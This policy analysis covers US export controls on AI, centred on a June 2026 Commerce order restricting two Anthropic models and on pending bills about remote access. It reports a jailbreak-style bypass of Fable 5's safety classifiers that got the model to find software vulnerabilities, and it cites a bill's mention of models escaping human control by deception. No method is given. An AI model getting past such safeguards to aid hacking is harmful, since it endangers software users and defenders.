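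The programme may not change what anyone buys. Winter-Levy and Tawil raised this problem in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), while applications were still open. They wanted the administration to use the programme for economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If Microsoft would have won a contract without help, federal support for it does not draw any customer away from a Chinese supplier.

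In its call for proposals, the International Trade Administration says it generally sees a stronger case for packages aimed at markets where American involvement could sway a choice between American technology and that of a country of concern. But the Commerce Department may designate a package for any foreign market, and at least some of the companies it chose were already established abroad. Salesforce, for instance, says its technology supports government work in more than 30 countries. A better test of the programme will be whether the consortia win contracts that Chinese suppliers would otherwise have won.

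In an analysis summarised by WorldECR (2025), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics pointed to a different reason for the change in policy. He argued that advanced capabilities will spread "no matter what the US does" if Chinese companies keep releasing open models not far behind the best closed American ones. On that view, withholding American weights costs sales and delays other countries only briefly.

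This is a good argument against controlling models that open-weight developers have already matched, which the 2025 rule exempted. The argument is weaker for a closed model that is clearly ahead. Even a short lead could matter if the closed model can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can, such as finding serious flaws in widely used software. The usefulness of weight controls therefore depends on the size of the lead and on which abilities only the closed model has.

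The main objection to promoting exports without a rule on weights comes from BIS's own reasoning in January 2025 that more copies abroad give thieves more targets. A successful export programme could put copies in more data centres, under more operators and legal systems. Commerce answers, at least for the Gulf, that its deals contain "rigorous" security requirements and that BIS will check compliance. Those measures address theft and the misuse of chips, but they leave the developer to decide which foreign companies may hold its model.

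The government can promote exports without giving up that decision. The 2025 executive order assumes that export controls will continue. Commerce is both promoting and controlling chip sales in Qatar. It agreed to authorise a fixed number of chips, divided them between named groups of users and set security terms. It could treat closed weights the same way, but it would first need a rule or an order requiring permission to export them.

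## The June 2026 licence order on two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to get permission before exporting two of its closed models. He withdrew the requirement eighteen days later. His order went further than BIS's AI Diffusion Rule because it also restricted use of the models over a network.

### Release and shutdown

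Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like attempts at hacking. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a model this capable and had let only a handful of organisations use one, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

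On Friday, June 12, the White House called Anthropic at about 1 p.m. and demanded that it disable the new models within roughly an hour and a half, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that a named transaction or item now needs a licence, without issuing a public rule. Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026), the requirement covered giving access to foreign nationals anywhere in the world.

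Anthropic's own foreign employees needed a licence too, even if they worked in California. The export regulations treat people as foreign if they are neither American citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and treat companies as foreign if they are incorporated abroad. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality and immigration status of every user. It could not reliably check this in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

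Business customers would also have had trouble sorting users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for internal tools and automated agents that called the models through an API. For example, an American firm's programming software might pass a Canadian employee's request to Fable 5 without the employee knowing which model answered.

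### What the two sides said

Amazon researchers had found a prompting method that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Officials had reason to take the report seriously because Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks considered the bypass serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had turned to export controls only after the company refused. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks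 foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). This is a reasonable argument for a temporary restriction, because a model that finds flaws quickly does most harm before defenders have had time to fix them.

Anthropic disputed the facts and the remedy. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It had reviewed what it believed was the underlying report and found the vulnerabilities minor. In later tests, it found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Before the release, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it probe Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours. Anthropic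 argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, developers could release almost no new models.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before June 12. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, while the official who spoke to Axios said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause it.

Anthropic had good evidence that this bypass added little to what attackers could already do. That does not fully answer the government's concern, because Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. A broad enough bypass could therefore give the public something close to Mythos 5, and Anthropic accepted that someone would probably find one eventually. It relied on making such a bypass hard to develop and on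 monitoring to catch it early. The government was in effect asking whether those measures were enough for a model open to hundreds of millions of people, and the limited effect of this one bypass could not answer that question either way.

Some observers suspected another motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist. A federal judge ruled for Anthropic on the blacklisting in August (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026), but a divided appeals panel later found that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order.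 But officials also asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of its next model, which suggests that their concern about hacking extended beyond Anthropic.

### The exemption and the withdrawal

Freifeld and Shepardson reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters) that Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

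On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He had decided that safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners", listed in an annex, to use Mythos 5. The annex named more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use the model without a licence. Lutnick kept the right to change the scope of the licence requirement if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

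The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for four days the version with fewer safeguards was available again while the safer one stayed off. This makes sense if Commerce cared most about who was using the model, since it could check a list of institutions but not the general public. Semafor also reported that officials had worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Export licensing suits that problem better than a weakness in a public product, because BIS knows who the recipient is and can refuse the licence.

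Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented".

| Period | Who needed a licence | What Anthropic offered |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 to 26 | All foreign nationals, for both models | Neither model, to anyone |
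| June 26 to 30 | All foreign nationals for Fable 5; those outside Anthropic and the listed institutions for Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations |
| From June 30 | Nobody | Fable 5 worldwide from July 1; Mythos 5 to selected partners |

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier stops a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reported that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the case for shutting off the model looks weaker, but the Center's view is known only from Anthropic's account.

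Anthropic also gave the government four undertakings:

- **Testing before release.** Designated agencies get early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and Anthropic's staff will help with the tests.
- **Sharing information.** Anthropic will tell officials about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and let them test its fixes.
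- **Joint research.** It will set up teams to work on government priorities and provide computing power for official testing.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of these undertakings continued existing work, including Anthropic's part in preparing the June 2 executive order on frontier AI. But most concern future models and go well beyond repairing Fable 5. None covers where Anthropic keeps its weights or which foreign companies may hold them. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

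The government also kept some informal influence over Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give partners the model once the controls ended, but it wrote that day that it was still coordinating with officials on expanding access to other American and foreign partners.

### The legal grounds in the letter

Lawyers at first had to guess which legal authority Lutnick was using. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed to BIS's power to require a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, which BIS had often used in letters about chips for China. In his letter, which Reuters saw on June 15 and Bloomberg published the next day, Lutnick cited two other provisions.

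One was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, the part of ECRA that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

It is unclear whether Commerce took the steps needed to use this authority. On June 18 four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a list of questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they understood ECRA to require, before identifying the models as an emerging technology. Commerce had very little time to do either, because Anthropic released the models on a Tuesday and Lutnick restricted them that Friday.

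The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for seeing such a risk.

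But Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using this provision so broadly. Commerce could reply that a Chinese agency might obtain the model through an intermediary in France or Japan, but that argument is much stronger for copies of the weights than for online access. A customer in France who uses Fable 5 over the internet has no copy to pass on. The customer could share an account or forward the answers, but Anthropic could close the account.

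### Whether remote access is an export

Both provisions apply to exports, reexports and transfers. If using a model on Anthropic's servers doesn't count as any of these, neither provision gives Commerce authority over ordinary customers, however serious the danger.

BIS had addressed similar questions in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, BIS has consistently held that giving someone remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, and the industry had relied on them widely. An agency can change how it interprets its regulations, but Lutnick did not announce that BIS had done so or explain why these models were different.

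The answer also depends on what Commerce was controlling. The weights are the easiest case. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and sending a copy abroad looks much like any other export of technical information. Giving a foreign employee in California access to the weights would probably be a deemed export. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would not have affected Fable 5's users. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

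The model as a whole is harder to fit into the law. Lutnick named "Claude Mythos 5" and "Claude Fable 5" as the controlled items. Mayer Brown believes this would be the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its weights or source code. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify one. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word did not refer to AI models.

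Rozenshtein suggests Commerce might instead control the model's outputs. If Fable 5 wrote instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, those instructions could count as technology under the EAR, and they would clearly have reached the user. This theory avoids much of the difficulty about remote access, but it covers only dangerous answers. It would not explain why a Canadian needed a licence to have Fable 5 correct a business letter. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

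That leaves **access to the running model**, which is what Lutnick's order restricted in practice. The Harvard Law Review blog's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* tests this theory most closely, starting with foreign users inside the United States. The EAR treat them as receiving an export only if somebody releases technology or source code to them. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone using Fable 5 receives answers without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. The essay concludes that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch".

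Commerce's best reply may be that remote access allows distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a rival. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. Under the EAR, giving a foreigner in the United States object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. The essay argues that a chatbot's answer should likewise not count as a release just because it could be used for distillation.

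The comparison is persuasive but not exact. A distiller does not need to recover the original weights, and the new model may be useful even if it is not as good. Still, distillation requires a huge number of questions. The risk of distillation could therefore justify restricting bulk use by suspected competitors, but it is a poor reason to treat a single question from a foreign student as an export.

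Commerce does not need the deemed-export rule for users abroad, because sending an item out of the country also counts as an export. But it would still have to identify what Anthropic had sent. Reddie (2026), a public policy professor at Berkeley, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology" in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

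In the government's favour, the export lawyer Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that an advanced model is the kind of civilian and military capability they exist to govern. Rozenshtein also found the legal framework plausible, at least before he had seen the letter. These are good reasons to think that Congress could give Commerce power over remote access, but they do less to show that it already has. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to add that power. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take this as a sign that Commerce lacked it, though the inference is not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

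None of Commerce's other options would clearly have supported the same order. ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations, but it covered only weights, so enforcing it would not have stopped customers from using the models. The Harvard essay dismisses classifying the models under an ECCN because it wrongly assumes that BIS had already rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. The essay also considers the Treasury Department's sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which already restrict some cloud services to Russia. But that law does not allow controls on "informational materials", and the Treasury has no close equivalent of an is-informed letter.

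### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

Legion claimed that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It argued that no export control classification covered access to a model in the cloud (Hale, *'Way out of line'*, 2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which IEEPA protects. That argument would matter only if the court found that IEEPA limited Commerce's powers under ECRA, a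 separate statute.

The court never decided any of this. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once it had Fable 5 back. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the suit had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Commerce's theory therefore remains untested in court, and Commerce could try it on another developer.

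Short orders are hard to challenge because a company that loses access has little to gain from continuing a lawsuit after it gets the service back. The developer has the most at stake, but it has to negotiate with the officials it would be suing. Anthropic complied while objecting publicly, and settled the matter through talks.

### One-company orders as a substitute for a rule

The obvious advantage of an is-informed letter is speed. Commerce went from a phone call to a binding order in a little over four hours, whereas it took eighteen months to remove the AI Diffusion Rule. If a newly released model really were about to help a hostile state attack power stations, a rule that arrived months later would be of little use.

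Letters are also easy to adjust. Lutnick could exempt 100 institutions after two weeks and everyone else four days later, without amending a regulation. Letters also let BIS respond to what a model does rather than to its training compute. BIS could lift the requirement once Anthropic had improved its safeguards, whereas the same improvement would not have freed an exporter from the licence requirement under ECCN 4E091.

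However, that flexibility depends on criteria that nobody outside the government knows. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a developer could tell before a release whether the control covered its weights. In June 2026, other developers could not tell whether a similar weakness in their own models would lead to a similar letter. The four House members asked Commerce whether it had tested all models against the same standard and what would persuade it to lift the restriction. With no published standard to meet, Anthropic had to learn through negotiation what would satisfy officials.

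Secrecy makes this worse. The government does not normally publish is-informed letters, and the public learned the legal grounds for this one only because journalists obtained a copy. Confidentiality makes sense when BIS wants to stop a shipment to a suspicious buyer without alerting them, but it is much harder to defend when the order affects hundreds of millions of customers, who will notice that the product has disappeared.

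The order was broad partly because it applied an export tool to a public service. A letter about chips usually concerns particular customers, and the exporter can keep selling to everyone else. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans in time, so an order about foreigners also cut off American hospitals, banks and security teams. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objected that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. But Anthropic disabled both models within hours, so a hosted model does have a chokepoint.

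Commerce was still taking applications for its AI export programme when Lutnick issued the order, so the administration was asking allied governments to build on American models while showing that it could cut them off from one without notice. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. An ally worried about this might choose an open-weight model, even a less capable one, because nobody can switch it off remotely.

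Several critics of the order did not object to the government having such a power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set standards and a defined process. Mayer Brown suggested the more modest step of having BIS publish technical criteria in a temporary category of its control list, ECCN 0Y521.

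A one-company letter would be easier to defend if it covered only weights. Sending a copy abroad is much closer to an ordinary export, and a developer knows which companies it is giving the file to, so it would not need to check every user's nationality. Since BIS deleted ECCN 4E091 in November 2026, such a letter is also its quickest way to stop a particular transfer. But BIS would have to learn of the transfer in time. The 2025 rule required the developer to go to BIS first. Without a published rule, a developer that has received no letter can send its weights to a foreign company before BIS knows about the transfer.

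## Bills to give Commerce clear authority over AI models and remote access

Lawyers disputed the June order because ECRA does not clearly cover AI models or their use over a network. Members of Congress had been trying to fix both problems since 2024. The ENFORCE Act would have given Commerce explicit authority over powerful AI systems, and the Remote Access Security Act would let it license remote use of controlled items. Both bills won large majorities when they came to a vote, but neither had become law by early December 2026.

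### The ENFORCE Act of 2024

Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) on May 8, 2024, with another Republican and two Democrats. According to a committee summary, the sponsors were concerned that an American company could sell a powerful AI system to China without applying for a licence, even though BIS could block exports of the chips used to build it.

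The bill would have amended ECRA to let the president control "covered artificial intelligence systems". It defined an AI system as any software or hardware implementation of AI, including model weights. A covered system had to perform well at tasks that seriously threatened national security and foreign policy. The bill's examples were helping people obtain weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets, and escaping human control by deception.

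The definition also covered models that someone could foreseeably modify to do these things, and models similar to ones that had unexpectedly developed such abilities. It applied regardless of safeguards, so Claude Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, would very probably have qualified however good its classifiers were. By contrast, Commerce lifted its order in June 2026 after Anthropic improved the classifiers.

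Commerce would have had a year to replace this interim definition with a permanent one, written with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and would then have had to keep it up to date. The interim definition only set the limits of the president's power, and nobody would have needed a licence until the government chose to require one. The committee's summary stresses that the bill gave BIS authority without obliging BIS to use it. The same wording would have made a poor licensing rule, since a developer can hardly know what somebody might foreseeably turn its model into.

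The government could have required Americans, wherever they were, to get a licence before exporting a covered system or supporting its development, use or operation. The committee wanted BIS to be able to respond when American researchers went to work in Chinese AI labs, and to require security checks before American labs collaborated with labs linked to the Chinese military. BIS's later control on weights would not have stopped an engineer from taking general expertise to a new employer.

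The ENFORCE Act's wording went well beyond the committee's examples. It covered items that ECRA did not otherwise control and had no exemption for open-weight models, so the government could have tried to require a licence before a developer published its weights. A developer that serves foreign customers from its own machines also arguably supports the "use" and "operation" of its model. On that reading, the Act would have given Commerce a much better basis for the June order than the provisions Lutnick cited.

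The International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects informational materials, except for exports controlled under a statute that Congress has since repealed. The ENFORCE Act would have replaced the reference to that statute with one to ECRA. Legion LegalTech would then have had a harder time arguing in its lawsuit that the emergency powers law protected Fable 5's answers, provided that Commerce had validly controlled them under ECRA.

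Supporters presented the bill as a clarification. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China*, argued that it imposed no new restrictions and only settled that BIS's authority extended to the weights of covered systems. The law firm Snell & Wilmer, in *The ENFORCE Act*, wrote more cautiously that BIS "arguably lacks" authority over AI systems without the bill. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* agreed that this bill and an early version of the Remote Access Security Act would probably limit adversaries' access to American technology, but warned that the controls could be too strict and broad. The ENFORCE Act gives some grounds for that worry because it would have left almost every decision about scope to the executive branch.

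The committee amended the bill and approved it 43 to 3 on May 22, 2024, the last action recorded in LegiScan's *US HB8315*. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025. Ten days later, BIS's own weight control took effect under the existing ECRA. So BIS evidently believed that it did not need the bill to control weights, though no court ever tested that belief.

The bill does not appear to have been reintroduced. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated in June, includes no successor among its bills on developers and deployers, and it describes none of those introduced since May 2025 as requiring a licence for model weights.

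### Two versions of the Remote Access Security Act

Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current House bill, H.R. 2683, in April 2025. The House had passed an earlier version by voice vote in September 2024, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152*, but it never left the Senate Banking Committee. Lawler's bill cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 51 votes to 0 and the full House by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. All 22 opponents were Republicans, as Chemical Facility Security News noted in *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The bill then went to the same Senate committee.

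That committee already had a Senate bill with the same name, S. 3519. Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced this *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in December with Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and one other senator from each party.

Both bills would add remote access to the activities that ECRA lets the government regulate, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require licences and punish violations by either the foreign user or the access provider. The provider would probably apply for the licence in most cases, since BIS can enforce its rules more easily against an American cloud company than against a customer in Shenzhen. Neither bill obliges BIS to impose any requirement.

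The bills define remote access very differently. The House text appears in the Congressional Record debate titled *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

| | House bill, H.R. 2683 | Senate bill, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Item used | Anything under American export jurisdiction | Only items on BIS's control list |
| User | Any foreign person | A "foreign person of concern" |
| Connection | Any network, including the internet | Cloud infrastructure services |
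| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| What Commerce must find | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Duration | No end date | Ten years |

The term "foreign person of concern" covers the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, companies located or headquartered in those countries, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. It also covers any "person subject to the jurisdiction" of those governments. That could be read to include a Chinese citizen living in Canada, although the senators may have meant only people inside the four countries.

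Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican who supported the bill, incorrectly told the House that it defined remote access as access by foreign persons of concern from the four countries. That definition is in the Senate version. The version the House was about to vote on covered every foreign person, including, for example, a student in France.

In 2024, the ENFORCE Act's list of dangerous abilities described American models that might need a licence for export. The senators reused the list almost word for word in S. 3519 to describe models that a foreign customer might train on American chips. The bill's other examples of serious risk are access to capabilities designed for offensive hacking, and surveillance that undermines human rights.

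### Whether the bills reach hosted models

S. 3519 almost certainly does not cover ordinary use of a model like Fable 5. It takes its definition of a cloud infrastructure service from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which distinguishes renting basic computing resources, on which customers run software of their choice, from using an application that the provider runs. A chatbot and a typical API for a closed model are both applications. The bill also covers only items on the control list, and BIS removed model weights from that list in November 2026. Putting them back would not bring ordinary use under the bill, because the customer would still be using an application.

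The required finding is another obstacle. Commerce restricted Fable 5 three days after its release because of what hackers might do with it. The department would have struggled to show so soon that use of the model "has demonstrated" a serious risk.

The House bill is much broader. Weights held on an American server are normally under American export jurisdiction, even if the control list doesn't name them. Commerce could argue that a customer in Paris who asks Fable 5 questions has remote "access" to those weights. Anthropic could reply, as critics of the June order did, that the customer receives only answers. But somebody who rents a chip never receives the chip either, so if that counts as access, Commerce could reasonably argue that using a hosted model does too.

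Commerce could also treat the chip as the item, since anyone who asks Fable 5 a question is using controlled chips. But that theory would cover a vast range of online services that run on similar hardware, and Commerce would still have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk.

The 2024 version of the bill (U.S. Congress) would have made the argument about weights easier in one respect. It defined remote access as network access "to use the functions of the item", which describes fairly well what a chatbot user does with a model. However, it applied only to items on the control list. The 2025 House bill dropped both the phrase and the restriction.

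The supporters' speeches, however, suggest a narrower reading. Lawler said that the Chinese Communist Party could reach American technology through the cloud, and Baumgartner gave the example of a Chinese firm renting a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data centre. Nobody in the House debate discussed a foreigner using an American chatbot. A court that considered Congress's intent might therefore read the bill as covering only rented computing power.

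Even the House bill would not have provided clear legal authority for the June order as Lutnick wrote it, because he relied partly on ECRA's section on emerging technologies and neither bill adds remote access to that section. Commerce would have had to cite the new general power instead.

The House bill would, however, have helped Commerce control remote access by foreign users inside the United States. Its definition requires only that the user be in a different place from the item, so it covers a Canadian in Chicago using a model on a server in Virginia. S. 3519 does not cover that user.

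The two bills would have required Commerce to keep Congress informed of any regulations it planned on remote access, including the risks they addressed and their economic effects. Because a letter to one company is not a regulation in the usual sense, Commerce could argue that it did not have to notify Congress before issuing another order like the one Anthropic received.

### The case for and against licensing remote access

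Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, summed up the main argument for the bills when he said in the House debate that China shouldn't be able to rent technology it can't buy. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Senator Dave McCormick's office, 2025), McCormick said that hostile actors could train models on American chips and that BIS had "no authority to require a license". The advocacy group FDD Action said in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that entities under Chinese Communist Party control had already used American computing power this way, and it wanted cloud companies to check who their customers were.

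These are good arguments for controlling chip rentals, because a Chinese developer that rents enough chips can train a model, keep the weights and continue using them after the rental ends. The arguments are weaker for licensing every foreign user of a hosted model, since those users don't receive the weights.

McCormick's statement was also awkward for the administration, because six months after he said BIS could not require a licence for remote access to chips, Commerce required one for remote access to models.

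The House debated the bill for about 14 minutes, and nobody spoke against it, including the 22 Republicans who voted no. Gabe Amo, the Rhode Island Democrat who led for his party, spent part of the debate criticising the president for abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule without a replacement.

The senators' additions to S. 3519 suggest the likely objections. Commerce would have to tell Congress how its regulations might affect the competitiveness of American cloud companies, and report within a year on how to protect applicants' privacy and reduce their costs. S. 3519 also limits which countries and services are covered, which gives most foreign customers less reason to fear being cut off, whereas the House bill relies on Commerce to show restraint.

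BIS's November 2026 rule also makes the bills less urgent, because it requires licences for chips going to foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers. On chips, the bills would most clearly add authority over rentals from data centres in the United States, since no hardware crosses a border in those deals.

### Senator Hawley's ban and the other China bills

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a much simpler rule in early 2025. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, S. 321, would ban exports of AI technology to China, imports of AI technology developed or produced there, and work by American developers to advance AI capabilities inside China, according to Steptoe's tracker. Under such a ban, an American company could not send its weights to a Chinese one or apply for a licence to do so.

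Under the ban, a company in a third country could still receive the weights and pass them on to China, unless the law also covered reexports. Open-weight models would also be a problem. An American developer that posts weights online makes them available in China, and an American start-up that downloads a Chinese model is arguably importing Chinese technology. A strict reading of the ban would therefore conflict with the administration's support for American open models and deprive many American developers of Chinese models they use.

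Representative Mark Green, a Tennessee Republican, took a similar but more flexible approach in the China Technology Transfer Control Act, H.R. 1122. It would direct the president to control exports to China of technology and intellectual property important to the national interest, including AI. Both bills were introduced before BIS decided to stop enforcing the weight control, and neither had moved past introduction by June 2026.

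The bills compare as follows on the ways a foreign actor could obtain an American model's capabilities:

| Bill | Who would need permission | For what, and to whom | Routes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act | Americans anywhere, if the government required it | Exporting a covered system or supporting its development or use; no fixed list of recipients | Authorised transfers; possibly publication and remote access |
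| H.R. 2683 | The provider or the user, if BIS required it | Remote access by any foreign person | Remote access, if the courts accept that using a model is access to an item |
| S. 3519 | The provider or the user, if BIS required it | Rented computing power for persons of concern from four countries | None directly, though distillers would find it harder to rent chips |
| S. 321 | Nobody, because it is a ban | AI technology going to China | Authorised transfers to China; possibly publication |

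None of these bills would do much about theft. The ENFORCE Act and H.R. 2683 could slow distillation if BIS restricted suspected competitors' access to hosted models, although other bills in Congress address distillation directly.

The better-known chip bills do not cover model weights. The Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) applies to integrated circuits and products containing them, and the GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to countries of concern.

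### Congress after the June order

Two weeks after the June order, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report to Commerce suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill is not an obvious answer to the order. It concerns rented chips and requires no licence, and its sponsors were trying to close the same loophole as Lawler and McCormick.

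IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) describes four more bills that Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced in August. One would require an annual assessment of China's AI capabilities, including its models. Others would let BIS hire up to 25 outside specialists at a time and require it to review whether American affiliates of restricted foreign companies can obtain products that their parents cannot, but none of the four would specify whether a model is an exportable item.

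The remaining bill would extend the period for bringing cases under ECRA from five years to ten. If Congress applied the change to past conduct, it could affect anyone who sent controlled weights abroad while BIS was not enforcing its rule. A transfer made in June 2025, for example, could lead to a case as late as 2035.

### The year-end defence bill

Export control bills often need to be attached to a larger bill to pass. The best chance of passing any of these proposals before the end of the year was the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a group of export control bills aimed at China. *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) predicted objections from the White House and industry. The year before, the GAIN AI Act had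 passed the Senate but was left out of the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026).

On December 3 Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding three chip measures to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this a significant endorsement. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed, and lists the measures as AI OVERWATCH, a bill on tracking exported chips, and a bill on chip-making machines.

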